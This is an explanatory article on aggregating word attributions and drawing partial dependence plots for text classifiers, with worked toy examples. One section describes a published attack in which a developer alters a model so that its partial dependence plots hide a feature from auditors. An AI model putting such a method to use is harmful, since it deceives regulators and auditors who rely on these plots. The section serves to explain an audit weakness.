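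Attribution scores contain noise, so a word that the model ignores rarely scores exactly 0. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out that these small errors can add up to a high total for a frequent word like "the". Suppose the errors average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and "the" appears twice in each of 1,000 reviews. The absolute values average about 0.4, so they add up to about 800. If "good" appears 200 times with a mean absolute score of 1.8, its total is only 360.

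Keeping the signs of the scores lets most random errors cancel. The total for "the" then typically falls within about 22 of zero, compared with +280 for "good". Errors that always have the same sign don't cancel. With its default settings, LIME gave "The", "film" and "was" a score of +0.13 each in "The film was not good", and such scores would add up over a whole collection.

*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020) measures global importance by summing LIME scores. For its ordinary film-review classifiers, LIME picked out words like "plot", "of" and "to" in individual reviews. The study treats this as a sign that those classifiers are harder to interpret, but LIME's own errors could produce the same words.

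Means have the opposite problem, because a word that appears once has only one score, so its error isn't averaged out. Suppose the noise is the same and the collection contains 1,000 words that appear once each and have no effect on the model. Two or three of them will probably score above +1.4 by chance and outrank "good". A chart of means therefore needs a minimum number of texts per word, and each bar should be labeled with the number of texts behind it.

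Error bars help with rare words but not with words with mixed scores. The standard error for "good" in the ten reviews is 0.4, so its error bar runs from 1.0 to 1.8, and none of the ten scores falls in that range.

The 2023 study instead uses a probabilistic model that allows for noise and irrelevant occurrences. It works with anchors, words whose presence is enough to keep a prediction nearly fixed when the rest of the text changes. In a spam-detection example, the method found a better set of words in a few seconds than sums and averages did in ten minutes.

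### One spelling, several behaviours

Grouping scores by spelling combines the verb in "I like this film" with the preposition in "It looks like a sequel". If the verb scores +1, the preposition scores 0, and one occurrence in five is the verb, the mean is +0.2, which describes neither use. Tagging each word's part of speech before averaging would separate these two uses, but it would still combine "good" with the "good" in "not good".

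Researchers sometimes deliberately pool word scores into categories. *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (2025) builds on a score that Gamboa and Lee proposed in 2024 to measure how much each word contributes to a language model's biased behaviour. Gamboa and Lee found that words linked to crime, intimacy and helping could push models towards bias. Scoring categories like these takes fewer texts than scoring single words, and a chart of ten categories is easier to read than one of 10,000 words. However, one or two words may be responsible for a category's whole bar.

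A bar of zero doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant either. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives a function that depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point in the data. For a similar example with two words, suppose the logit is *g* − 2*gn*, where *g* and *n* again stand for "good" and "not", and every review with "good" also contains "not". Adding "good" first raises the logit by 1, and adding it second lowers the logit by 1, so its Shapley value is 0 in every review. But deleting "good" from a review that contains it raises the logit from −1 to 0.

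The paper's example suggests a solution, because the SHAP values are no longer all 0 once the inputs include combinations that the data lacked. Likewise, a single review with "good" but without "not" gives "good" a score of +1.

### T-EBAnO's two global indexes

Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, avoid some of these problems by making a separate ranking for each class. Their system, T-EBAnO, first explains single texts by removing groups of words:

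1. Cluster the words of the text according to the vectors that the network computes for them, trying several numbers of clusters.
2. Remove one cluster at a time and run the model again.
3. Score each cluster by how much the probability of the predicted class changes.

If *p* is the probability before the removal and *q* the probability after it, the score is

nPIR = *x* / (1 + |*x*|), where *x* = (*p* − *q*) × (*p*/*q* + *q*/*p*)

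The normalised perturbation influence relation (nPIR) is a score between −1 and 1. Removing "good" from "The film was good" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.50, which gives *x* = 0.89 and an nPIR of 0.47. Removing "not" from "The film was not good" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.82 to 0.12, which gives an nPIR of 0.83.

For the global ranking, T-EBAnO keeps only the highest-scoring cluster of each text and reduces its words to their dictionary forms. The Global Absolute Influence (GAI) of a word *l* for a class *c* is

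GAI(*c*, *l*) = sum over texts predicted as *c* of [copies of *l* in the top cluster × max(0, nPIR)] / number of texts predicted as *c*

The Global Relative Influence (GRI) subtracts the word's average influence on the other classes:

GRI(*c*, *l*) = max(0, GAI(*c*, *l*) − average GAI of *l* for the other classes)

If the clustering isolates "good" and "not" in the ten reviews, "good" gets a GAI of 0.47 for "positive" and "not" gets 0.83 for "negative". The two reviews with "not" no longer pull down the score for "good". But "good" gets 0 for "negative", because it was not in the top cluster of those reviews, so the chart doesn't show its second behaviour.

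Ventura and colleagues computed the indexes for two classifiers, using 2,250 comments for one and 400 reviews for the other. The first, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), separated toxic from clean comments with 90% accuracy. The second, a BERT model, classified IMDb reviews with 86% accuracy. The researchers also applied the local method to BERT, ALBERT and ULMFiT on two more tasks, sorting news by topic and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Accuracy on these tasks ranged from 71% to 94%.

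For toxic comments, the highest GAI values were 0.31 for "stupid", 0.28 for the surname of a politician, 0.26 for "people", 0.17 for "idiot" and 0.15 for "white". "Black" and "woman" each had a GRI of 0.10. A global ranking is useful here because a developer who sees a surname in second place knows what to investigate. But the value does not show when the name matters. The same classifier gave a toxicity of 0.17 to a sentence calling that politician "an awesome man" and 0.89 to one calling him "an intellectual".

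No word scored above 0.04 for clean comments. Ventura and colleagues think a comment counts as clean by default, so no particular words mark it as clean. This fits their local results, in which they found a highly influential group of words in 99% of toxic comments but only 15% of clean ones.

The film-review results are less convincing. Ventura and colleagues give most of the values below, and the rest follow from the formula:

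| Word | GAI, positive | GAI, negative | GRI, positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| movie | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| one | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| like | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| good | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| great | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| love | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

(The paper gives the GRI values of "film" and "movie" the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

"Film" ranks first for positive reviews on both indexes. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the model uses such neutral words together with words that express a mood. A simpler explanation is that GAI gives every word in the top cluster the cluster's full score, and gives it again each time the word is repeated. In one of their examples, the top cluster for a negative review is "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie", with an nPIR of 0.98. "Movie" therefore gets as much credit as "awful", although removing only "awful"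 and "bad" had at least as strong an effect. A common word that often shares a cluster with sentiment words will end up near the top of the ranking.

The word "book" has a GRI of 0.07 for negative reviews, the same as "worst". Ventura and colleagues found in the data that reviewers tend to dislike films based on books, and they describe the association as a bias that the model learned. With about 200 negative predictions, a GRI of 0.07 corresponds to a total of about 14. Fifteen mentions of "book" in a handful of reviews could produce that total, so the finding needs a direct test on more reviews.

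### What T-EBAnO's evaluations cover

The survey of T-EBAnO had 108 participants, mostly with experience in machine learning. Each rated two groups of highlighted words in each of 20 texts as not relevant, relevant or very relevant, giving 4,320 judgements. One group had a high nPIR and the other was neutral. The average ratings largely followed the nPIR, and the participants agreed fairly well with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

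These judgements concern local scores, not the global indexes. They also measure plausibility, and the survey used only correctly classified texts, where the words a sensible reader would choose are likely to match those an accurate model relies on.

A deletion test addresses faithfulness more directly. Removing the top 20% of words from IMDb reviews lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 71% with T-EBAnO, 59% with SHAP and 48% with LIME. The test favors T-EBAnO because it also chooses its clusters by deletion. T-EBAnO's speed is a clearer benefit for building a global ranking. It took 38 seconds per review on one processor, compared with 304 for LIME and 484 for SHAP, so explaining 400 reviews would take about 4, 34 and 54 hours respectively.

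### Prediction Slope

Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Deep NLP Explainer*, propose a cheaper score that works with any text classifier. They feed a text to the model one word at a time and record how the output changes as each word arrives:

*Sᵢ* = *F*(*x*₀, …, *xᵢ*) − *F*(*x*₀, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *xᵢ* is the word at position *i* and *F* is the model's output. A word's global importance is its mean slope over all documents that contain it. A text of *n* words needs only about *n* model calls, and the slopes add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty text.

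Unlike a Shapley value, Prediction Slope uses only the order in which the author wrote the words. In "The film was not good", "not" changes the logit by −0.5 and "good" then changes it by −1.0. In "The film was good, not long", "good" comes first and changes the logit by +2, and "not" then changes it by −3.5. Both words get different scores in the two sentences, even though the review model ignores word order and gives both sentences a logit of −1.5.

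The global ranking also depends on word order. With eight plain reviews and two that read "The film was not good", "good" has an importance of +1.4 and "not" has −0.5. If the two reviews instead read "The film was good, not long", the values become +2.0 and −3.5. None of the ten logits has changed, but "not" is now more important than "good" rather than less. Word order also affects real networks because the model has to classify an unfinished text at each step, and that text may be unlike its training data.

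Marzban and Crick tested the scores by training new classifiers on only the most important words according to a transformer. They compared these classifiers with ones trained on random words and on words from an earlier ranking based on the filters of a convolutional network. The full vocabulary gave an accuracy of 84% on IMDb reviews and 74% on Stack Overflow questions with 20 possible tags. On IMDb, the top 2% of words, about 460, nearly matched the full vocabulary with either ranking, while random words did poorly. On Stack Overflow, the filter-based ranking slightly beat the full vocabulary with only 0.5% of the words, about 140, while Prediction Slope did worse at the smallest vocabulary sizes.

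This shows that the words predict the labels, which is useful for building a small, fast classifier, but it is weak evidence about what the original transformer used. Suppose the words "masterpiece", "awful" and "boring" were offered as an explanation of the review model. A new classifier trained on those words would do well, although the review model ignores all three. The test can also give a correct explanation a low score. Ventura and colleagues found a review whose classification changed from negative to positive when they removed two occurrences of "there". An accurate explanation of that model's behaviour should include "there", but the word would hardly help a new classifier.

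The two rankings came from different kinds of network but performed equally well on IMDb, which suggests that the test mostly measures the vocabulary of film reviews. A useful control would be a list chosen directly from the labels, such as the words whose frequency differs most between positive and negative reviews. If that list did as well, we could learn nothing about the transformer from the retraining results. A deletion test on the transformer itself would be better evidence.

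### Grouping texts before averaging

When a model behaves differently in different kinds of text, several rankings can describe it better than one. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, let the scores themselves decide the groups. Their method, Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), has four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of each score and divide by the total, so that each case has shares that add up to 1.
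2. Measure how much the feature rankings of each pair of cases differ.
3. Sort the cases into *K* groups around *K* typical cases, called medoids.
4. Report the shares of each medoid and the size of its group.

For the ten reviews, a sensible grouping would show that "good" has 100% of the importance in eight reviews, and that "not" has 78% and "good" 22% in the other two. This is far more informative than an average of +1.4. It still doesn't show that "good" lowers the logit in the second group, because the first step discards the signs.

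Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B, only one of which was useful in each case. When each was useful half the time, GAM with LIME scores found groups of 953 and 1,047 cases. A had a share of 0.93 in one group, and B had a share of 0.95 in the other. When A was useful in 75% of cases, its group contained 72% of them. But the groups depended heavily on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, the group for A contained only 610 of 2,000 cases, although A was useful in at least half the cases in both experiments. The group sizes also varied greatly with the reference input.

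Their other tests used tabular data on mushrooms, irises and loan applications. In one, 55 crowdworkers saw GAM's bar charts and had to remove the three least important features. In 94% of cases they chose the three that contained only random noise. In another, 55 credit specialists compared GAM with SP-LIME, which picks a small, varied set of local explanations to represent the rest. They split almost evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference.

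Text needs a different measure of distance. One of GAM's two measures is

distance = sum over features *i* of *aᵢ* × *bᵢ* × (rank of *i* in *a* − rank of *i* in *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the shares for two cases. This works for a table, where every case has a value for every feature. A word that is missing from a text has a share of 0, so two reviews with no words in common have a distance of 0, the same as two identical reviews. GAM's other measure has the same fault. Adding up the absolute differences between the shares avoids it, and gives a distance of 1.56 between the two kinds of review in the example. Keeping the signs would also separate reviews where "good" helps from reviews where it hurts.

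The groups can also come from outside the model. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) groups remarks by dialogue act, such as asking a question. The study compared separate lists of important words for each act with one list for the whole dataset. In a deletion test that removed up to 20 words, the separate lists explained individual predictions better for every dataset, class and combining rule. Groups like these are easier to name than clusters of scores, but they help only if the model behaves differently in each one.

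### A chart that describes only the corpus

H2O's Driverless AI has a plot called NLP Tokens, which displays a "global importance" for each word in a collection. The number is the word's inverse document frequency (IDF), a standard measure of rarity. In its simplest form it is

IDF = log(number of texts / number of texts that contain the word)

"Good" appears in all ten reviews, so its IDF is log(10/10) = 0. "Not" appears in two, so its IDF is log(10/2) = 1.6. If only one review mentions "Tuesday", that word's IDF is log(10/1) = 2.3, which puts it at the top of the chart even though the review model ignores it. The plot's "local importance" is the IDF multiplied by how often the word appears in the chosen text, so it doesn't involve the model either.

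The plot is a reasonable way to look at a vocabulary, and H2O's manual explains how the program calculates the values. But the plot appears on the model interpretation page, next to plots that do depend on the model's output, so a user who reads only the title could mistake a rare word for an influential one. One of those other plots fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions and uses its coefficients as word importances. It misses interactions between words but, unlike the first plot, would change if someone replaced the classifier.

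The random-weights check from the mosaic tests also works for global rankings. If the same words rank highest when the model's weights are random, the ranking reflects the texts or the scoring method rather than what the trained model has learned.

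## Drawing and checking partial dependence plots for text

A global ranking condenses each word's local scores into one number. A partial dependence plot uses the model's outputs directly to show how their average changes as one feature changes. With a table of numbers, the analyst only has to overwrite a column and rerun the model, but with free text, someone has to rewrite the texts. This rewriting causes most of the problems with these plots.

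### The calculation

Let *v* be a value of the feature, and let *xᵢ* be everything in text *i* except that feature. For a collection of *N* texts,

PD(*v*) = [ *f*(*v*, *x*₁) + *f*(*v*, *x*₂) + … + *f*(*v*, *x_N*) ] / *N*

The ICE curve of text *i* is *f*(*v*, *xᵢ*) without averaging over texts. To plot the ICE and partial dependence curves together, the analyst copies every text once for each value on the horizontal axis, runs the model on the copies, and draws a thin line for each text and a thick line for the average.

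A plot of 1,000 texts at ten values takes 10,000 model calls. The ICE curves require no extra calls, because they use the same outputs as the average. *Woodelf++* (2026) presents a much faster algorithm for ensembles of decision trees, but it relies on the structure of the trees and doesn't help with a neural network.

The names vary between programs. In Google's What-If Tool, a program for probing models, "partial dependence plot" means the curve for a single data point (an ICE curve), and "global" refers to the average. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe both versions in *The What-If Tool*.

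The vertical axis can show the probability or the logit. SelfExplainML's documentation page *PDP (Partial Dependence Plot)* uses the log odds for binary classifiers, which is the logit in the review example. If a word adds 1 to the logit of every review, its ICE lines are parallel on the logit scale but not on the probability scale, because the word changes probabilities near 0 or 1 less than those near 0.5.

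Parallel lines mean the feature has the same effect in every text. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the average alone can never show this. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) explains that when the lines are parallel, the partial dependence plot recovers the feature's effect exactly, apart from a constant. In the review example, the lines for "good" are not parallel.

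### Finding a horizontal axis

For a numerical feature, the What-If Tool runs the model at ten evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values in the data. For a categorical feature, it draws a column for each of the most common values. It draws no plot when every value is unique, because such a feature is usually an identifier. A column of film reviews falls under the same rule, since hardly any two reviews are identical. Whole reviews also have no natural order, and giving every row the same review would leave nothing to average over. The analyst therefore has to choose a property of the texts to vary:

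| Axis | How to change it | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| A word, present or absent | Insert or delete the word | Length, grammar and sometimes the meaning of other words |
| Number of times a word occurs | Insert or delete copies | Length, and the text becomes repetitive |
| Text length | Cut or pad the text | The content |
| A slot in a template | Fill it from an ordered list of words | Nothing, if every word fits the grammar |
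| A table column beside the text | Overwrite the column | Nothing in the text, though the two may contradict each other |
| Style, such as complexity | Rewrite the text | Often length, tone and spelling |

Only the template slot and the table column let an analyst change the feature without changing the rest of the text. A table column could be the star rating that a model reads along with a review. *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control* (2024) used this kind of axis for a model that writes in the style of a given author. The model received a list of linguistic attributes before the author's first sentence. The study changed one attribute at a time, kept the others fixed, and generated a new text after each change. The procedure is the same as for a partial dependence plot, except that the vertical axis showed how often the attribute moved in the right direction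 in the generated text instead of an average output.

An analyst might fill the slot in the template "The film was ___" with "awful", "poor", "fine", "good" and "superb". The review model's logits are 0, 0, 0, +2 and 0. The spike at "good" shows that the model reacts to that one word rather than to praise in general. The order of the words has to come from outside the model, for example from people's ratings, because sorting them by the model's own outputs would produce a rising line for any model. The plot describes only the template. Filling the same slot in real reviews is closer to normal use and resembles how some scoring methods replace an absent word.

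Varying a word count usually requires strange edits, such as adding a third "good" to get "The film was good good good". The review model's line is flat after the first "good", but a trained network may respond to the repetition itself.

Text length is the hardest of these axes to isolate. Suppose we shorten "The film was not good" by keeping only its last few words. The logit is +2 for "good" and −1.5 for "not good" and all longer versions. If we keep the first few words instead, the logit is 0 for one to three words, −0.5 for four and −1.5 for five. The review model doesn't use length, but both curves change with length because shortening the text can remove "not" or "good". The curves differ because the two methods remove these words at different lengths.

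Sometimes the analyst shortens the context deliberately, to study the effect of the lost content. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, track how a language model's predictions change with context length and use the differences to score parts of the context. Their method needs only token probabilities.

Lengths and counts also need well-chosen points. In Wexler and colleagues' example census data, about 90% of people have no capital gains, and a few have up to $100,000. Their neural network treated small gains, but not zero or large gains, as a sign of lower income. Ten evenly spaced points are about $11,000 apart and could miss this dip, so their tool lets users set their own range. Review lengths are similarly uneven, and points at the deciles, with a tenth of the texts between each point and the next, fit them better than evenly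 spaced points.

### Changing a style by rewriting

Inserting a single word can't reliably change a property like sentiment or complexity, so the usual approach is to have a language model rewrite each text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this approach for reward models, which score language models' responses during training. They asked GPT-4o to reverse one attribute of each text and change nothing else, but it also made other changes, such as nearly always correcting typos. In one review, the writer called a film the worst and claimed to have given it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating, so the new review contradicts itself.

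Their solution is to rewrite each text twice. Suppose a reward model adds 2 for positive sentiment and subtracts 1 for typos. A negative response with typos scores −1. The positive rewrite has no typos and scores 2, so the difference of 3 overstates the effect of sentiment. Rewriting that version back to negative, still without typos, gives a text that scores 0. The difference between the two rewrites is 2, which is the correct effect.

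This works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effects simply add to the effect of the attribute. A model with strong interactions, like the review model, can violate the second condition. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, and don't claim that they hold in general.

### H2O's plots for words

H2O's Driverless AI offers a partial dependence plot for text. According to *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, the plot shows the average output with a token left in its text and with the token removed, each with a band of one standard deviation on either side. A grey line shows the same two outputs for one chosen text, making it an ICE curve with two points. This description covers removing a token from texts that contain it, but not how texts that never contained it enter the average, which can change the result considerably.

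A related plot uses the leave-one-out method, which H2O calls leave-one-covariate-out (a covariate is an input feature). If a text lacks the token, the program first appends it to test it on every row. H2O's tutorial *Task 7* describes only removing tokens, so a user who relies on it won't know that part of a word's global importance may come from texts that originally lacked the word.

By default, the program calculates global importance for only 20 tokens. It picks tokens spaced evenly by TF-IDF score, the measure of frequency and rarity used in its token chart, so they are a mix of common and rare words rather than the 20 most influential.

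An appended word often breaks the sentence. Adding "good" to "The film was long" gives "The film was long good", and a reader has to guess whether an "and" or a "but" is missing. Adding "not" to "The film was good" gives "The film was good not", which looks like either an error or a joke that takes back the praise. An appended "like" has no object, so it is neither the verb in "I like this film" nor the preposition in "It looks like a sequel". Few training reviews are likely to end in these ways, so insertion has the same problem with off-distribution text as deletion tests.

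Inserting the word in a grammatical position creates a different problem, because the position determines the meaning. "The film was not long" can become "The good film was not long", which is praise, or "The film was not long or good", which is criticism. The review model gives both a logit of −1.5, but a better model should score them differently, and its curve would then depend on where the analyst put the word.

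*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports similar difficulties in a study that needed texts without a certain name. Every text in the original data contained either "John" or "James". Replacing "James" with a random word could make the sentence incoherent. Deleting the name could do the same, and it also shortened those texts, so a classifier could tell the two groups apart by length.

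H2O also offers partial dependence plots for a random forest that it trains to imitate the original model. For text, the forest's input is a table with one column per token, so the program can change a single column without writing a new text. This avoids the problems with grammar, but the plot describes the forest rather than the original model. The table doesn't record word order, so the plot can't show anything that the original model learned from it.

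### When the average hides the effect

In the review example, the plot for "good" is flat when two-thirds of the reviews contain "not". A collection of nine reviews shows the calculation. Three read "The film was good" and six read "The film was not long". The review model gives them these logits with and without "good":

| Reviews | Without "good" | With "good" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 without "not" | 0 | +2 | +2 |
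| 6 with "not" | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Average of all nine | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

The average is (3 × 0 − 6 × 0.5)/9 = −1/3 without "good" and (3 × 2 − 6 × 1.5)/9 = −1/3 with it, so the partial dependence plot is flat even though every ICE line slopes. Plotting the probability instead gives a nearly flat line, with the average falling from 0.418 to 0.415.

H2O's bands would give a hint here, because the standard deviation on the logit scale rises from 0.24 without "good" to 1.65 with it, and the band widens sharply around a flat line. But the bands measure the spread of the outputs, not the spread of the effects. If half the texts moved from −1 to +1 and the other half from +1 to −1, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 1 at both points, so the plot would show a flat line and a band of constant width even though every output had moved by 2.

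Splitting the texts into groups solves the problem when the analyst knows which feature is responsible. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* splits penguins by species to explain a model that predicts their sex from their measurements. Its first plot combines all the species, and separate curves for each species give a more nuanced picture. In the nine reviews, the line for reviews without "not" would rise by 2, and the line for those with "not" would fall by 1.

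If a share *q* of the reviews contains "not", the average change is 2 − 3*q*. With five such reviews out of nine, "good" raises the average by 0.33, and with seven it lowers the average by 0.33. With six, the average stays the same, so one review more or less determines the direction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against partial dependence plots for small datasets and for models with strong interactions, and this example has both.

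Flat ICE lines are much better evidence than a flat average that a model isn't using a feature. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher who loaded 2,000 data points and a regression model that was already in use. The researcher expected one feature to matter, but its curve was flat for every data point they looked at. They then found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model, which earlier checks had missed for some time.

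### Which texts to edit

The nine reviews give five different answers about "good", depending on which texts the analyst edits and which texts enter the average:

| Comparison | Without "good" | With "good" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "good" from the three reviews that have it | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| The same removal, averaged over all nine reviews | −0.33 | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| Add "good" to the six reviews that lack it | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
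| Remove or add it as needed in all nine | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Compare the two groups without editing | −0.5 | +2 | +2.5 |

Only the fourth row matches the formula for partial dependence. H2O's description of its text plot fits either of the first two rows. In the second row, the difference shrinks as the word becomes rarer, because more of the texts stay the same.

Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect on texts that have an attribute from the effect on texts that lack it, and advise choosing the one that suits the question. The first row shows what "good" contributes to the reviews that use it, and the third shows what would happen if other reviewers used the word. Reporting these two effects separately requires no extra model calls and would have revealed the opposite effects behind the flat line.

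The method in the last row involves no editing, but it can show an effect where there is none. Suppose five reviews read "The film was good with popcorn" and five read "The film was long". The review model ignores "popcorn", but the reviews with the word have an average logit of 2 and the others have an average of 0, because the first five also contain "good". The partial dependence of "popcorn" is 0, because the average logit is (5 × 2 + 5 × 0)/10 = 1 whether all ten reviews contain the word or none do.

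Statisticians call the graph of such group averages a marginal plot. It shows whether reviews that mention popcorn tend to get higher outputs, but not whether the word is the reason. Reber and colleagues similarly note that if the negative responses in a dataset also have more typos, comparing them with the positive ones can suggest a large effect of sentiment even when the reward model ignores sentiment.

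### Combinations that never occur

Partial dependence gave the right answer for "popcorn", but only by running the model on reviews that aren't in the collection, because "popcorn" and "good" always appear together in the real ones. The review model's outputs are known for every combination of words, but a trained network's outputs may be arbitrary for combinations absent from its training data.

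A second model has the logit 2*g* + 4*p*(1 − *g*), where *g* and *p* equal 1 when "good" and "popcorn" are present and 0 otherwise. It gives the same outputs as the review model for the ten real reviews, but it gives a logit of 4 to any review with "popcorn" and without "good". For this model, the partial dependence of "popcorn" therefore rises from 1 to 3. Whether the difference between the models matters depends on the reviews the model will process later. Film-goers can easily mention popcorn without praising the film, so the plot may be a useful warning.

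Other combinations of feature values are impossible. *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment* (2026) examines models that predict how difficult a sentence is for language learners. One feature is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls mechanically as sentences get longer. A ten-word sentence with nine different words has a ratio of 0.9. If an analyst changes the length to 20 but leaves the number of different words at nine and the ratio at 0.9, the row describes an impossible sentence, because 9/20 is 0.45. The analyst has to decide which of the other two features to let change.

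A standard remedy is accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu published in 2020. *Woodelf++* describes it as partial dependence that focuses on cases whose own value is close to the plotted value. The method divides the feature's range into steps. For each step, it takes only the texts whose real value falls within it, changes that value from the step's lower end to its upper end, and averages the change in output. The curve is the running total of these averages.

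Suppose a model reads a review together with a rating of one to three stars. The collection has a harsh review with one star, a lukewarm review with two and a rave with three. The model outputs the number of stars, except that it outputs 10 for the strange combinations of a rave with one star and a harsh review with three:

| Stars | Harsh | Lukewarm | Rave | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
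| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5.33 | 2 |

The partial dependence curve falls and then rises because it includes both strange combinations. ALE uses the harsh and lukewarm reviews for the step from one star to two, and the lukewarm review and the rave for the step from two to three. Every change in the prediction is +1, so the ALE curve rises steadily and matches the model's behavior on plausible reviews.

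For text, ALE helps less than this example suggests. A word that is either present or absent has only one step, from absent to present, and every text belongs to it. ALE therefore gives the same result as partial dependence, including the false rise of 2 for "popcorn" in the second model. An unordered list of words has no neighbouring values, so it has no steps. ALE is more useful for length, where it might compare versions of a review with 90 and 110 words rather than 20 and 500. These edits are smaller, but someone still has to choose which words to add or remove.

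ALE also averages within each step, so opposite effects can still cancel. Xin and colleagues cite Grömping's 2020 argument that partial dependence is conceptually sounder than ALE or marginal plots.

### An attack on partial dependence plots

Because partial dependence uses unrealistic combinations, a dishonest developer can change the model's outputs on those combinations and leave its real predictions almost untouched. Xin and colleagues showed how to do this in 2024. Their altered model has three parts: the original model, a classifier that recognises unrealistic inputs, and a set of false outputs for those inputs. To bring the plot to a chosen height at some value of the feature, the false output must be

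γ = [ target − (1 − λ) × ρ ] / λ

where λ is the share of the edited inputs that the classifier recognises as unrealistic, and ρ is the original model's average output on the rest.

Suppose that, in the ten-review example, a model gives a logit of 2 to reviews with "popcorn" and 0 to the others, and its developer wants a flat partial dependence plot at 1. When every review contains the word, half the texts look real and have a logit of 2, so the false output for the other half must be (1 − 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 0. When no review contains it, the realistic half has a logit of 0, so the false output must be (1 − 0)/0.5 = 2.

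| Review contains | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| "Popcorn" and "good" | 2 | 2 |
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| "Popcorn" only | 2 | 0 |
| "Good" only | 0 | 2 |

The altered model makes the same predictions for all ten reviews, but its partial dependence on "popcorn" is flat. The ICE lines are flat as well, so drawing them would not expose the change. The altered model has the same outputs as one that simply uses "good". When two words always occur together, an auditor can't tell from real texts which one a model relies on, and needs texts that contain only one of them.

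Xin and colleagues tested the attack on tables rather than text. In one test, a model predicted insurance claims from 14 features in a dataset of 100,000 records, and the attack flattened the plots for the driver's age and the vehicle's value. The driver's age had a correlation of up to 0.92 with other features. In the other test, a model predicted reoffending among 5,836 offenders in Florida, and the attack flattened the plots for age and race. The strongest correlation with age was only 0.58 in absolute value. In a simulation with six features, correlations of 0.3 between every pair were enough for the attack to work.

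The altered models kept almost all of the original predictions. Labelling more inputs as unrealistic made the plots flatter but changed more of the real predictions. Unlike an earlier attack, which manipulated the data behind the plot, this one changes the model, so an auditor can inspect the data and find nothing wrong. This matters in insurance, where US guidelines for regulators call for companies that use tree-based models to supply plots of how each feature relates to the outcome.

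The attack might be easier with text, because appending a word often creates an obvious grammatical error that the classifier can detect. This is a guess, since Xin and colleagues did not try the attack on text.

### The few published plots for neural text models

There is little published evidence about how well partial dependence works for neural text models. One of the few examples is *Predicting Legal Proceedings Status* (2020), which classifies Brazilian court cases as archived, active or suspended from their five most recent texts. The model compares each of nine filters with every token in a text and keeps each filter's highest similarity. A recurrent network then predicts the status from these numbers. Each plot has one filter's number on the horizontal axis and shows how the average probability of each status changes with it. The curves are centred on zero to make them easier to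 compare.

The tokens most similar to filter 6 included "final storage of docket" and "final remittance to origin", and its curves separated archived cases from the other two classes. Filter 7, which was also close to "temporarily stored docket", raised the probability of both archived and suspended cases. Filter 8 matched "incident", "collect" and "paycheck" and had almost no effect. The curves are plausible because they agree with the meaning of the phrases.

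Plotting against an internal number avoids rewriting any text, but it can still produce unrealistic combinations. "Final storage of docket" has a similarity of 0.46 with filter 6 and 0.47 with filter 7, so a real text that contains it scores high on both, but the plot raises one score and leaves the other unchanged. No token has a similarity above 0.46 with filter 6, so any part of its curve beyond that point doesn't correspond to a possible text.

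General guides offer little help with text. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) covers methods for models ranging from classical to large language models, but its example of partial dependence is a random forest for housing data. H2O's documentation explains how to read its text plots but reports no test of their accuracy. Reber and colleagues come closer by editing real texts and correcting for the side effects, but they estimate a single difference rather than a curve. There appears to be no published experiment that draws these plots for a transformer by editing real texts and checks them against a known effect, or that tests how well people read them.

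### Checking a plot

The ICE lines should come first, because they show whether the average describes any of the texts. If the lines start at very different heights, it helps to centre them by subtracting each line's value at one end of the axis. The centred lines for the nine reviews all start at 0, with three ending at +2 and six at −1. Goldstein and colleagues also colour the lines by a second feature. In their data on Boston house prices, the average line for the age of homes was nearly flat, but the colours suggested that predicted prices rose with age in areas with larger homes and fell in areas with smaller ones.

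With text, an analyst can also sort the lines by slope and read the reviews at both extremes. This might reveal "not" as the cause even if no one had suspected it.

The plot should also show where the real data are. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE line at the case's real value and mark the deciles along the axis. For a word, two counts are enough, such as "3 reviews contain 'good' and 6 do not". Where few texts have real values, the curve depends mostly on edited texts, so it is better to end the axis earlier. Redrawing the plot from random resamples of the texts shows how much the average depends on the particular collection, but it can't reveal errors that all the edited texts share.

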